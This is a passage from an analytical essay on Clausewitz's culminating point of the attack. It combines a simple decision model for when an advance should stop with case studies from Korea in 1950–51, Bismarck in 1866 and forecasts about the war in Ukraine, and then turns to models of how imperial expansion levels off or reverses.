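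Clausewitz says the commander can only guess at these things, and must hit the right answer as a marksman hits a target. In the invented campaign of the earlier sections, changing only the assumption about how the defender's people would respond moved the point of equal numbers by nearly 200 km. A sense of danger and responsibility makes judgment harder. Clausewitz observes that most generals would rather stop well short than come too close, while bold and enterprising ones often go too far. He counts both as misses, but a general who stops short may have judged correctly.

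### A rule for stopping

The best place to stop depends on where the point probably lies and on how the cost of going too far compares with the cost of stopping too soon. Suppose each kilometre past the point costs c_o and each kilometre short of it costs c_u. Let F(s) be the probability, in the commander's own estimate, that the point lies within the first s kilometres. When he has advanced that far, one more kilometre costs him c_o with probability F(s) and saves him c_u with probability 1 − F(s). He should go on while the expected saving is larger, and stop when the two are equal, which happens when:

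F(s) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

For example, suppose the point is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 300 km away, and each kilometre past it does four times as much harm as each kilometre short of it. The formula gives 1/5, so the commander should stop a fifth of the way through the range, at 140 km. In the table, each kilometre short of the point counts as a loss of 1 and each kilometre past it as a loss of 4.

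| Stops at | Average distance short | Average distance past | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 100 km | 0 km | 100 |
| 140 km | 64 km | 4 km | 80 |
| 200 km | 25 km | 25 km | 125 |
| 300 km | 0 km | 100 km | 400 |

The expected loss from stopping at 200 km, the middle of the range, is more than one and a half times the expected loss from stopping at 140 km. A commander who follows the rule will stop short of the culminating point four times in five. Clausewitz says most generals stop short, but this doesn't show that they are timid, because they may think, as he did, that a reversal is much worse than a missed opportunity.

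Better information helps this commander a lot. If his scouts can narrow the range to between 180 and 220 km, he should stop at 188 km, and his average penalty falls from 80 to 16.

The rule assumes that the loss from going too far grows steadily with distance, but Clausewitz expected it to rise more abruptly. If passing the point by any distance brought an extra loss of 100, the commander in the example should stop at 120 km. If the extra loss were 200, he should not go beyond 100 km.

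The answer changes again if the enemy's capital is within reach and its fall might end the war. Suppose the capital is 240 km away, the commander is sure he can reach it, and peace would be worth 300 on the same scale. If the enemy makes peace, there is no counterattack and so no loss from having gone too far. If the enemy fights on, the average loss from advancing to 240 km is 205. Advancing is therefore better than stopping at 140 km if the chance of peace is above about 25%. If peace is worth only 100, the chance must be above 41%.

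With a prize like this, a compromise may be the worst plan. A commander who halts at 220 km loses 160 on average and doesn't take the capital. He should either stop early or go all the way, which is close to Clausewitz's defence of the march on Moscow. But the choice now depends on one guess about the enemy's will. If the chance of peace is really 10% and the commander believes it is 40%, he will go on and lose about 155 on average.

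### Korea, 1950–51

The Chicago Boyz blog post *Carl von Clausewitz, On War, Book VII, Chapters 5 and 22* describes the first year of the Korean War as three advances that each went too far.

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 with about ten divisions and drove the American and South Korean forces back to a small area around the port of Pusan. According to *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (Cohen, 1988), heavy losses and overstretched supply lines had weakened the attackers by September. American analysts later estimated that a North Korean division needed over 200 tons of supplies a day to fight, and that by early autumn some were getting a tenth of that. On 15 September the Americans landed behind the North Koreans at Inchon, and the invading army collapsed.

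The North Koreans seem to have misjudged who would join the war. Cohen finds no evidence that any Communist leader expected the United States to intervene on a large scale before August. An earlier halt might not have saved them, since President Truman authorised American ground troops within five days of the invasion. A reader's comment on the Chicago Boyz post suggests that another hundred Soviet tanks might have finished the campaign at Pusan. If so, the invasion was more like a gamble on winning the war outright than an advance that should have stopped halfway.

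The UN forces, under General Douglas MacArthur, then crossed the old border at the 38th parallel and advanced toward the Yalu River, the frontier with China. In late November a Chinese force of about 300,000 men attacked them. Over the next two months the UN forces retreated about 200 miles and lost Seoul for the second time in the war.

MacArthur's command had plenty of warning that China might intervene. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Cohen and Rose, 2001) describes what American officials learned and how they interpreted it.

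| Date in 1950 | Evidence | American assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | China's foreign minister warns, through the Indian ambassador, that China will fight if American troops enter North Korea | The threat may be hollow |
| 15 October | A unit near the Yalu reports Chinese troops entering Korea | MacArthur tells Truman there is little chance of large-scale intervention |
| 30 October | MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, questions 16 Chinese prisoners | Willoughby calls them stragglers |
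| Early November | Intercepted messages reveal an order for 30,000 maps of Korea, enough for about 30 divisions | The CIA thinks China wants to protect its border and the power stations on the Yalu |
| 24 November | Field reports have identified 12 Chinese divisions in Korea | A national estimate finds no sign that China has decided on an offensive |

China had 30 divisions in Korea by the middle of November, as the order for maps had suggested.

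MacArthur's headquarters tracked the Chinese build-up in Manchuria fairly well, with its estimate rising from 116,000 men in July to at least 415,000 in early November. But it badly underestimated the number of troops who had already crossed the Yalu into Korea. On 25 November it put them at 70,000, less than a quarter of the true number. The Chinese hid well on the march, and their units below regimental level had no radios for the Americans to intercept.

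Officials in Washington and Tokyo were confident for different reasons. In Washington, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that China would attack in force only if the Soviet Union wanted a world war. In Tokyo, MacArthur's staff had studied the North Korean defeat, credited much of it to air power, and assumed that bombing would cripple the Chinese as well. But the Chinese needed fewer supplies and preferred to attack at night and at close quarters. Cohen thinks the deeper failure was misjudging how the Chinese would fight, while Rose puts more weight on the belief that Moscow decided everything. Thomas Patton, who worked on the subject until 1952, objected in *A Personal Perspective* (2002) that Rose's article was "unbalanced and incomplete" and unfair to the analysts.

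The Chinese also misled the Americans about the size of the Chinese force. They attacked in late October, mauled several regiments, and broke off in early November. Their commander, Peng Dehuai, later explained that he had wanted to look weak so that the enemy would grow arrogant and come further north. The pause may have been less deliberate than Peng suggested, because Chinese prisoners said they had crossed the river with less than two weeks' rations. Either way, American commanders took the pause for a retreat, but three more Chinese armies entered Korea during and after the attack.

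Some officials read the evidence correctly. Edmund Clubb, who ran the State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs, argued for three weeks in November that China had large aims. MacArthur's own headquarters warned early that month that China could promptly commit 29 divisions. If a major defeat would have been four times as bad as conquering the rest of North Korea was good, the final advance made sense only if the chance of a full-scale Chinese attack was below 20%. So low an estimate would have been hard to defend after the fighting at the start of November. The Claremont Review of Books argues that the UN forces should have stopped at the 38th parallel or at the narrow waist of the peninsula, because Washington had already decided to limit its effort in Korea.

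The Chinese then aimed to destroy the UN forces and restore Communist control. At the end of December, even the American Joint Chiefs thought the Chinese could drive the UN out of Korea. But in early February 1951, Peng told Mao that no quick victory was in sight. The advance ended south of Seoul, and the new American ground commander, Matthew Ridgway, pushed the Chinese back north with a series of limited attacks.

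These three reversals had very unequal consequences. North Korea lost its army and would probably have disappeared without Chinese help. The UN side lost what it had taken in the North but kept the South. China failed to win the whole peninsula, but it preserved North Korea, so it still gained from intervening.

### Bismarck after Königgrätz

Prussia defeated the main Austrian army at Königgrätz, in Bohemia, on 3 July 1866. King William of Prussia wanted to press on towards Vienna and take land from Austria. His chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, argued for immediate peace. The French emperor had offered to mediate, and Bismarck feared that France would enter the war if it continued. The two sides agreed preliminary terms within four weeks. Austria gave up its part in German affairs but lost no land to Prussia.

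Bismarck was judging what other states would do, since the Prussian army had just won and could have gone further. It was also unusually clear what he could lose by stopping too early or too late. He wanted Austria out of Germany and could achieve that without taking Vienna, so he would lose little by stopping short. If he went on and France joined the war, he might lose everything he had won. When the possible losses are this unequal, the rule is to stop early even if French intervention is fairly unlikely.

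No one can know whether France would have fought. Austria stayed neutral when Prussia went to war with France in 1870, which fits the view that mild terms had worked, though Austria had other reasons for staying out. Bismarck's judgment was not always so good. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he arguably went too far in the peace with France by insisting on taking Alsace and Lorraine. He may therefore have succeeded in 1866 partly because that decision was easier than others he faced.

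### Forecasts in Ukraine

Since 2022, analysts of the war in Ukraine have repeatedly said publicly that an offensive was about to culminate. *Has Russia Reached Its 'Culminating Point' in Ukraine?* (Saradzhyan, 2022) lists sixteen such statements about Russia from March to June of that year, ten of them from March. Readers can compare these dated forecasts with what happened next.

Russia's initial campaign aimed to seize Kyiv and other large cities and force a change of government. On 14 March, Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, said the Russians were about ten days from running out of the ammunition and men to keep up their assault. Five days later, Kagan, Barros and Stepanenko, writing for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, judged in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 19* that the campaign had already culminated. Russia was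 sending in reinforcements in small groups, and satellite images showed its troops near Kyiv digging trenches and sheltering their vehicles behind earth banks. Kagan, Barros and Stepanenko noted in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 23* that the Russians were by then also laying mines.

ISW was right that the attack on Kyiv had failed, but it wrongly expected the Russians to hold their positions around the city indefinitely. Russia began moving troops away by late March. On March 31, according to Critical Threats Project's *Ukraine Invasion Updates March 2022* (2022), Ukrainian forces were counterattacking around Kyiv and retaking ground as some Russian units withdrew. Russia gave up the ground it had taken there but saved many of the troops and used them in the east.

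Later forecasts had mixed results.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2022 | Russia's offensive will probably culminate when the battle for Sievierodonetsk ends | Russia took nearly all of Luhansk region by July, then stalled |
| 21 July 2022 | It will probably culminate without taking Sloviansk or Bakhmut | Neither city fell that year, but Russia took Bakhmut in May 2023 |
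| 27 December 2022 | The Russian attack on Bakhmut is probably culminating | Fresh troops revived it |
| August 2023 | Ukraine's counteroffensive will not reach Melitopol | It did not |
| August 2025 | Ukraine's front will collapse by October or November | It held |
| Summer 2026 | Russia's summer offensive is unlikely to reach its goals | Russia had not reached them by December |

ISW's forecasts in the summer of 2022 were its best. On 23 June, Ukrinform's *Russian offensive operations likely to stall in coming weeks* (2022) reported ISW's view that the attack would stall whether or not the Sievierodonetsk area fell, and that Ukraine would then have a chance to counterattack. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 21* again forecast a stall. The attack did stall, and that autumn Ukraine counterattacked and retook Kupiansk and Lyman, two towns Russia had captured earlier in the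 year. Other forecasters were less accurate. In May, the retired US Army officer John Spencer expected the battle for Ukraine to be over within weeks or months.

Bakhmut shows how such a forecast can go wrong. On 24 December 2022, Stepanenko, Bailey and colleagues wrote in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 24* that the Russian advance had probably slowed but that it was too early to say whether it had culminated. Three days later, ISW decided that it probably had. One reason, according to Polskie Radio's *Russian advance on Ukraine’s Bakhmut slowed by combat losses* (2022), was that the Russians were short of men and munitions and were attacking in squads instead of larger units.

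A month later, ISW called its own forecast "inaccurate" in the Critical Threats Project's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 31, 2023* (2023). It still thought that the Wagner Group, the private military company leading the attack, had culminated, but the Russian command had sent in enough regular troops to get the offensive moving again. ISW had described the troops at the front well enough but had not foreseen that their commanders would reinforce them.

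In August 2023 American intelligence agencies concluded that Ukraine's counteroffensive would not reach Melitopol, a city whose capture would have helped cut Russia's land route to Crimea. According to Kyiv Post's *Key Takeaways from the ISW*, ISW replied that it was premature to judge the operation's overall success. The counteroffensive never reached Melitopol, as the agencies had predicted. ISW had declared Russia's first campaign a failure after less than four weeks but wanted more time before judging Ukraine's. This might reflect a bias towards Ukraine, or just caution about an operation that was still gaining ground.

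The change from 2025 to 2026 was the hardest to foresee. In late November 2025, Mandiner's *Orosz-ukrán háború* (2025) described a Russian offensive on a scale not seen since the war began, with attacks in seven directions and fighting in eight towns. The Hungarian outlet said further Russian gains around Lyman were likely in the coming months. A forecast that simply extended the 2025 trend would have been badly wrong. Russia took about 4,850 square kilometres that year, by ISW's count, but only about 120 in the first ten months of 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026) reports. Around Lyman, the Ukrainians advanced instead. George Barros of ISW attributes the change to Ukrainian drones that could hit supply routes well behind the front, a capability Ukraine had lacked in 2025.

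Fraza's *Літній наступ РФ приречений* (2026) reported that ISW, in its forecast for the summer, cited Russia's difficulty in building up reserves, supplying its troops and keeping up the pace of its attacks. Russia gained about 38 square kilometres in July, compared with 456 a year earlier, according to UNIAN's *Наступ Росії провалився* (2026).

It is less clear that Russia had culminated. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine, Russia set stage for climax of Battle of Donbas* (2026) reports that Russian troops overran much of Kostiantynivka, one of the fortified cities Russia wanted, in May and June. In December they were still trying to cut the highway between Dobropillia and Kramatorsk, with partial success, according to UA.News' *The Situation on the Front Lines in December 2026* (2026). An army that is still attacking hasn't clearly met the doctrinal test. Russia also hadn't plainly gone too far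 in Clausewitz's sense, since it still held most of what it had conquered.

The Russian leadership had poor information about its own advance. According to Sega's *Руската армия провали плана на Путин за Донбас*, commanders promised President Putin in August 2025 that Ukraine's front would collapse by October or November. Sega says Moscow has postponed its deadline for taking all of the Donbas at least 16 times. On 16 October 2026 the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that his forces had seized more than 1,800 square kilometres since the start of September. *Russia's Army Bleeds Faster Than Ever and Still Walks Backwards* (Boserup, 2026) reports that ISW found a net loss of 122 square kilometres over the same period. ISW counts only what it can confirm from geolocated footage, so it may have missed some gains, but it is unlikely to have missed 1,900 square kilometres.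 Clausewitz's list of guesses is mostly about the enemy and other states, but a ruler whose generals exaggerate also has to guess about his own army.

### The hindsight objection

Many people call a place the culminating point only after an army has been beaten beyond it. If the term means only that, the theory can't be wrong, because the outcome alone decides whether an attacker went too far. The Claremont Review of Books says there is no obvious formula for finding the point "even in retrospect".

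Its example is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and then stopped. President George H. W. Bush's administration feared that going further would break up the coalition and draw the United States into an Iraqi civil war. For the next decade, critics said the administration had stopped too soon, and that a few more days or weeks of fighting would have destroyed the Republican Guard and brought down Saddam Hussein. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and struggled there for years, defenders of the 1991 decision claimed that events had proved it right. The later war doesn't settle the argument, because 1991 might have been a better time to remove Saddam than 2003.

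A commander who stops in time has a similar problem, since there is no defeat to show that he was right. A reader commenting on another Chicago Boyz post remarks that critics will say he should have gone one step further, and that it takes moral courage to stop anyway.

The objection that "culminating point" only describes past defeats applies to much of what people write about lost campaigns, but the forecasts from Ukraine show that analysts can also use the term to make testable predictions. ISW named an offensive and a date, turned out to be wrong about Bakhmut, and admitted it.

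However, some of these forecasts were too vague to test properly. In the passage reprinted in Prairie Pundit's *Another Russia operation in Ukraine begins to stall* (2022), ISW said that culminated Russian forces might "continue to attack aggressively" at Bakhmut but were very unlikely to make operationally significant gains. It did not say how much ground would count as significant. A better forecast would specify the troops, the period and the amount of ground, for example that a given force will gain less than 50 square kilometres in the next sixty days. It would also include the chance that fresh troops arrive, because their arrival upset the forecast for Bakhmut.

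A bad result doesn't prove that a commander judged badly, either. In the example with the 140 km halt, a commander who follows the rule will still go too far one time in five. To judge a commander fairly, a historian has to ask what the commander could have known and how likely he should have thought each outcome was. MacArthur's final advance looks bad by this standard because of the reports available in early November, and it would still look bad if the Chinese had stayed in the hills.

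### Signs that can be seen beforehand

Some signs show only that an attack has already stopped. The Russian trenches and mines around Kyiv were good evidence for Ukrainian commanders deciding when to counterattack, an opportunity Clausewitz wanted defenders to look for. They could not help Russian commanders judge when to stop, because those commanders had already ordered the digging. An attacker needs signs that appear while he can still choose where to halt.

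Supplies are probably the easiest of these to measure. A staff can compare what each division needs with what reaches it. The North Korean divisions receiving a tenth of their needs were in trouble before the Inchon landing. A commander can also compare replacements with losses. From January to August 2026, about 29,250 people a month signed contracts with the Russian defence ministry, according to an estimate by economist Janis Kluge in Mediafax's *ISW demontează mitul victoriei inevitabile a Rusiei în Ucraina* (2026). ISW put Russian losses at over 40,000 a month from July. Both figures are outside estimates, and some of the wounded return to duty, but a gap of that size would shrink an army if it lasted.

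Before its advance stops, an army also tends to gain less ground for each attack or each thousand casualties. In May 2026 Russia made more attacks than before and gained very little. This sign can mislead if the army is fighting through a fortified city with open country beyond.

A sign of exhaustion may lose that meaning when tactics change. In December 2022 the Institute for the Study of War took squad-sized Russian attacks at Bakhmut as evidence of exhaustion. By 2026 Russian infantry often advanced in groups of one to three because drones would find anything larger, and they had used similar tactics while making large gains in 2025.

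Uncommitted troops are the most important thing to watch and the easiest to misread. At Bakhmut they belonged to the attacker. In Korea they belonged to China, which had not yet openly entered the war, and American officers could count its divisions in Manchuria but could not tell whether it would use them. A commander who can't tell what a large force nearby will do can at least work out what an attack by that force would do to his army, and stop where his army could survive it.

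## When expansion levels off and when it reverses

Saying that an expanding power has reached its limits can mean that its next gain would take more resources than it brought in, or that it is about to lose what it already has. The first can happen without the second. A farmer whose farm has levelled off has ploughed every field worth ploughing, so he buys no more land but keeps harvesting. In a reversal, he would lose fields that he used to plough at a profit.

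In Clausewitz's account, an attacker risks both stalling and being driven back within a single campaign, because his surplus of strength shrinks with each advance and the enemy may then retake everything at once. The two outcomes are easier to tell apart when a state expands over decades, because the costs that make one more province unprofitable don't necessarily threaten the provinces it already holds.

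A reversal can also fall well short of collapse. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, which includes specialised work and central control (cited in Roman, 2023, *Theories and Models*). France lost Napoleon's conquests in 1814 and 1815 but kept its ministries, courts and tax offices.

### Strength and distance

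In 1962, the economist Kenneth Boulding offered a simple explanation of why expansion levels off. He argued that the military power a country can use falls with distance from home, and he called this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) explains that he drew the gradient by imagining two countries at different points on a line, each with a certain amount of power.

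Suppose the two capitals are 1,000 km apart. Country A has a strength of 100 at home and country B has 80, and each loses 1 for every 10 km from its capital. At 600 km from A's capital, both have a strength of 40. A is stronger up to that point and weaker beyond it, so A's expansion should stop there. B can't push A back from that point, because A is stronger everywhere closer to its own capital.

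If the capitals are a distance D apart, the strengths at home are A and B, and each side loses c per kilometre, the two are equal at this distance from A's capital:

D/2 + (A − B)/2c

According to Military Strategy Magazine, Boulding thought it made more sense for the United States to station troops in Europe than to add to its total forces, especially its nuclear ones. Troops already near where they might fight lose little strength in getting there.

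By 1964 Boulding believed that cheaper transport and long-range missiles were making distance less important. His diagram suggests that this would remove a protection that distance gave to the weaker side. If both sides in the example lose only half as much strength per kilometre, the point of equality moves from 600 km to 700 km. If they lose only a fifth as much, A is as strong as B in B's own capital. For two equally strong countries, the point of equality would stay halfway between them, however cheap transport became.

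The gradient can also become steeper again if an enemy attacks ships, ports and airfields, or strikes supply routes with drones, as Ukraine did in 2026. Scholars still defend Boulding's idea. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that researchers who forget the gradient misjudge two states' relative strength, which matters in the debate over whether equal or unequal power is more likely to start a conflict.

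Boulding's diagram doesn't explain why two countries would leave each other alone near the line, where their strengths are almost equal. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends his model by adding economies of scale in fighting and a fixed cost of entering a conflict. If entering costs 10, neither side will contest land from which it expects to gain less than 10. In an experiment, higher fixed costs made it more likely that each side would have a territory to itself, as the model predicted. Real governments have more at stake than the participants in an experiment, and may fight over a border village out of pride.

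### A circular territory

A ruler can be strong enough to take land that isn't worth having. Suppose a ruler governs a circular territory of radius r. Each unit of land yields ρ per period, and each unit of border costs g to guard. Moving the yield of one unit of land to the centre costs t per unit of distance. The numbers below are invented, and rivals are assumed not to react to the ruler's actions.

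The territory yields πρr² and costs 2πgr to guard. To find the cost of transport, divide the circle into thin rings. A ring at distance x has an area of 2πx times its width, and each unit of that area costs tx. Adding up the rings from the centre to the border gives (2/3)πtr³. The net return is therefore:

π(ρr² − 2gr − (2/3)tr³)

As the radius increases, this changes at a rate of 2π(ρr − g − tr²). Further growth pays only while that rate is positive, which is the case between these two radii:

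r = (ρ ± √(ρ² − 4gt)) / 2t

With ρ = 1, g = 9 and t = 0.01, the two radii are 10 and 90. The table shows the return at several sizes. The table and the other figures for this territory omit the common factor π.

| Radius | Yield | Guarding | Transport | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 180 | 7 | −87 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 900 | 833 | 767 |
| 90 | 8,100 | 1,620 | 4,860 | 1,620 |
| 120 | 14,400 | 2,160 | 11,520 | 720 |
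| 130 | 16,900 | 2,340 | 14,647 | −87 |

A very small territory has too much border for its area, and this territory runs at a loss until its radius is about 21. A ruler at radius 5 would gain nothing by growing to 15 but a good deal by growing to 50. He may therefore have to accept losses at first, or borrow, to reach a profitable size.

Beyond 90, each new ring costs more than it yields, but the territory as a whole stays in surplus until about 129. A ruler who checked only whether the territory was in surplus could expand to 120 without seeing a problem, although he would be earning less than half of what he earned at 90.

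The best radius for this territory depends mostly on the cost of transport. If t falls by half, the best radius rises from 90 to about 191, whereas halving the cost of guarding raises it only to about 95. The cost of guarding mostly determines the smallest size that yields a net gain, which falls from 21 to about 10 when that cost is halved.

Nothing here causes a reversal. If the ruler expands to 110 by mistake, he can give up the land beyond 90 and earn as much as if he had stopped there.

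### What turns a limit into a loss

A limit can become dangerous when the ruler learns of it late. Suppose he expands by 10 each period and learns what a new ring is worth four periods after taking it. By the time he learns that the ring at 90 only broke even, he has reached 130, where the whole territory loses 87 a period. With a delay of three periods, he would have stopped at 120, where the territory still runs a surplus.

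He might then retreat by 10 in each period, but he is still acting on reports that are four periods old. They still show losses after he has come back inside 90, so he keeps retreating until he reaches 50. The reports then improve, and he expands again to 130. If he never learns to allow for the delay, he will swing between 50 and 130 forever, repeatedly giving up land that was worth holding, and his average return will be about 73% of what he could earn by staying at 90.

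This ruler can abandon land for free, but a real one may have to fight his way out or resettle people who had trusted him to protect them. He may also fear that other provinces will revolt if they see him leave. In this example, retreating from 130 to 90 would raise the ruler's return by about 1,700 a period, so even a retreat that cost 5,000 would pay for itself in about three periods. But a ruler who is already in deficit may be unable to raise the money, in which case he stays where he is and his debts grow.

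If rivals become hostile enough to double the cost of guarding each unit of border, they wipe out the ruler's whole surplus at radius 90. His best response is to fall back to about 76, where he earns only about 114. If guarding costs rise slightly more, to above 18.75 per unit, no size yields a surplus. If the rivals relax when he halts or retreats, his costs fall again and his territory levels off, but if they see that he is weak and attack, he faces the kind of counterblow Clausewitz described.

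Damage to the home base has a similar effect. A ruler in deficit may tax his older provinces so heavily that farmers leave the land, or take so many men for the army that the harvest fails. If this cut the yield of every unit of land by a fifth, he would again lose the whole surplus at 90. If it cut the yield by about 31%, retreating to a smaller border wouldn't help, because no circle of any size would produce a surplus.

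These effects can reinforce one another. Late reports lead to a deficit, the deficit leads to higher taxes at home, and rivals notice that the ruler can't pay his garrisons. Any one of these effects may be mild enough for the territory to survive at a smaller size.

### Turchin's argument from feedback

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, argues in *Historical Dynamics* (2003) that theories in ordinary words are adequate when causes simply add up, but can be very misleading when causes are nonlinear or act after a delay. For example, few people would guess from a description of the ruler's rule for expanding that it produces swings between 50 and 130 instead of levelling off.

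*Long-Term Population Cycles in Human Societies* (Turchin, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of population growth by whether, and how quickly, a population's size affects its further growth. Without this feedback, a population grows without limit or shrinks to nothing. If feedback is fast, the population settles at an equilibrium. For instance, once animals have occupied every available territory, surplus animals survive poorly and rarely breed, so growth stops without delay. If feedback is slow, numbers tend to rise and fall in cycles. Predators, for example, take time to multiply after prey become plentiful. When prey become scarce, the predators die off slowly and keep eating in the meantime.

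*Of Voles and Men* (Meskill, 2009), a review of *Historical Dynamics*, describes how Turchin applied this distinction to states. The sociologist Randall Collins had explained the rise and fall of states partly by the resources they gain through conquest, the longer borders they have to defend and the longer routes between centre and edge. These are almost the same terms as in the circular territory. Turchin replied that these burdens should act fairly quickly, so they might explain why a state stops expanding but not why it later collapses. He thought that explaining the collapse required a delayed feedback or several feedbacks at once.

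The arithmetic of the circular territory supports this. With immediate reports the ruler stops at 90 and stays there, and with late ones he overshoots and loses land. But a delay has to be long compared with the speed of growth before it does much harm. A standard equation for growth with a delay is:

dx/dt = rx(t)[1 − x(t − τ)]

Here x is size as a fraction of the equilibrium, r is the early growth rate, and τ is the delay. If rτ is below about 0.37, growth levels off smoothly despite the delay. If rτ is between about 0.37 and 1.57, size overshoots the equilibrium and then settles in smaller and smaller swings. Above that, the swings continue indefinitely. A state that initially grows at 5% a year would therefore level off smoothly if the delay were less than about seven years, and would rise and fall indefinitely only if the delay were more than 31 years. Meskill's claim that growth can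 settle at an equilibrium only if the feedback is immediate is therefore too strict.

It is also doubtful that distance always causes problems quickly. Many of the German engines that lacked depots in 1941 broke down only in the winter, months after the invasion began. War debts and rebellions can take much longer to appear. Collins evidently thought that his theory could explain more than a halt, since he used it to predict the collapse of the Soviet Union. That forecast was correct, but one success is not much evidence. Turchin's distinction between fast and slow feedback is sound, but how quickly border and transport costs take effect must be established from evidence and may differ from one state to another.

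Turchin proposed slower causes. One is a decline in cohesion, which he called *asabiya*, a term from the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun. He argued that people on a frontier with a very different culture develop strong loyalty to their own side, which helps them build a large state. As the state expands, the frontier moves away from the state's old centre, where loyalty fades over generations.

To test this, Turchin divided Europe into more than 50 regions and recorded the presence of such frontiers century by century, which gave him over 2,000 data points. Frontiers preceded most of the later large states and predicted them better than Collins's theory did. Meskill points out that Turchin already knew where large states had formed when he drew the regions, so he may have adjusted them to fit without meaning to. The test is also better evidence about where large states begin than about why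 they fall.

Turchin attributes their fall mainly to population growth. *Cycles of War & Empire* quotes a passage in which he describes living standards declining and the elite turning to the state for jobs and income, which raises spending just as tax revenue falls. When the state runs out of money, it loses control of its army and police, and civil war follows. Population then falls, wages rise, and the cycle can begin again.

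Turchin expected a full cycle to last two or three centuries. He based this on a simple predator–prey model, in which the period is about 2π/r if the two populations change at similar rates, and assumed that human populations grow by 2% to 3% a year in good conditions. Chinese records seem to show large swings in population. Between 201 BCE and 960 CE, the population reached at least four peaks of 50 to 60 million and fell below 20 million in between. Scholars dispute the low figures, partly because a weak government may not have counted everyone. The records also don't show directly why states lose territory, since a state can lose half its people in a famine and keep its borders.

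Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026) similarly point out in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* that an empire whose growth depends only on its present size, under fixed rules, can approach a limit but cannot rise and then fall. It would have to pass through the same size twice, growing the first time and shrinking the second, which is impossible if size alone determines whether it grows or shrinks.

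They therefore add a second quantity, a burden of administration and coordination that they call the "chronophage", or time-eater. If x is the size of the empire, r its early growth rate and Ω the burden, their model is:

dx/dt = x(r − Ω) and dΩ/dt = αΩ

The empire grows until the burden equals r, then shrinks. Suppose the burden starts at a quarter of r and doubles every 50 years. Growth ends after 100 years, and after 150 the empire is shrinking at rate r. Because the burden grows with time and not with size, the timing is the same whether the empire has one province or fifty, and a ruler can't avoid decline by stopping early.

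Roman and colleagues have fitted the model to fourteen empires, but even a close fit is limited evidence about what caused their decline. The model cannot produce an empire that levels off and stays at its limit, so anyone who uses it already assumes a decline. The name they give the burden describes one possible cause, but other slowly growing pressures, such as the strength of rivals, could produce the same curve.

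Some states may decline even if their burdens don't grow. A state that conquers its neighbours probably has an unusually able ruler, an unusually united people or a run of luck. Its later rulers are likely to be closer to average and may lose provinces that only an exceptional founder could have held, so here too something other than size has changed.

### Growth that pays for itself

In the opposing view, a conqueror raises money and troops in one province and uses them to take another, which gives him more of both. If later provinces are no harder to hold than earlier ones, he has no reason to stop.

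If transport costs nothing, the circular territory grows at an increasing rate. Suppose the ruler starts at radius 30, each unit of land costs 1 to conquer, and he spends his whole surplus on conquest. His territory grows by 40% in the first period, 49% in the second, 58% in the third and 67% in the fourth. The rate rises because the border becomes shorter in proportion to the land inside it.

If the old transport cost returns, the same ruler still finances his own growth, but he doesn't stop at the best size. At 90 he has a surplus of 1,620, which he spends on land that costs more than it yields. His expansion slows as the surplus shrinks and ends near 129, the largest territory that can support itself. He has kept everything he took, but any increase in guarding costs would put him in deficit.

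The case for unlimited growth therefore depends on whether land further away costs more to hold. Sometimes a conquest makes the next one easier, as when the Soviet armies captured the railway beyond the Vistula in January 1945. A ruler may also avoid some transport costs by letting distant provinces use what they produce and pay for their own guards, though a province with its own troops may break away.

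Even if holding costs never rise, the land eventually runs out, and rivals may get little warning. A conqueror who starts with 1% of the land and grows by 50% a period will hold all of it within twelve periods. Two periods before he holds it all, he still has less than half. Rivals who wait until he is stronger than all of them combined will have little time to form an alliance.

They might not form one in time. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025) models the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's claim that power and resources in large groups inevitably fall into the hands of a few. In the model, members have the strongest incentive to gather power when they are evenly matched with all their competitors combined. That incentive is weak among many equals and strong among only a few, so a group that has begun to concentrate power may continue to. Papazyan concludes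 that current trends around the world will not correct themselves.

This is a theoretical result about power within groups, and conquerors may not behave the same way. It is also consistent with expansion levelling off. If the incentive to grow is strongest between equals, a leader far ahead of everyone else has less to gain from further growth and may stop without losing anything.

A long record of success doesn't show whether an expanding power is heading for a limit. In the circular territory, growth speeds up from radius 30 to about 52 whether or not there are transport costs. Over that range, an observer with only a map could not tell whether the territory would stop growing near radius 129 or keep growing until the land ran out. The observer would also need to know what it cost to hold the newest ring and how that compared with the previous ring.

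## The limits of growth for states and firms

Some political scientists think governments behave roughly as if they knew what the next province would cost and yield, although no real government has a table of these figures. Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, argues that a state tries to expand until the marginal cost of going further equals or exceeds the marginal benefit. By expansion he means political influence and control of trade as well as conquest. When most wealth came from farming, rulers usually had to take more land to get richer. An industrial state can also grow by investing at home and selling abroad.

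In Gilpin's account, expansion at first funds further expansion, because each conquest brings in more than it costs to hold, but the costs eventually catch up with the gains. Distance and difficult terrain weaken the state's forces. Other states form alliances against it, especially once there is little open land left between them. Groups far from the capital begin to think they would do better on their own. Growing wealth may also give more influence at home to people with no interest in further conquest. Gilpin cites the historian Mark Elvin, who suggested that the costs of the Chinese empire rose geometrically with its size while its resources rose only arithmetically.

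Gilpin argues that once a state has stopped expanding, the cost of keeping what it has tends to rise faster than its ability to pay. He divides national income into protection, consumption and investment. Rivals copy the state's weapons, so it has to buy better ones, and its people expect to live better than their parents did. If protection and consumption both take a larger share of income, less is left for investment. The economy then grows more slowly, which makes protection and consumption harder to afford.

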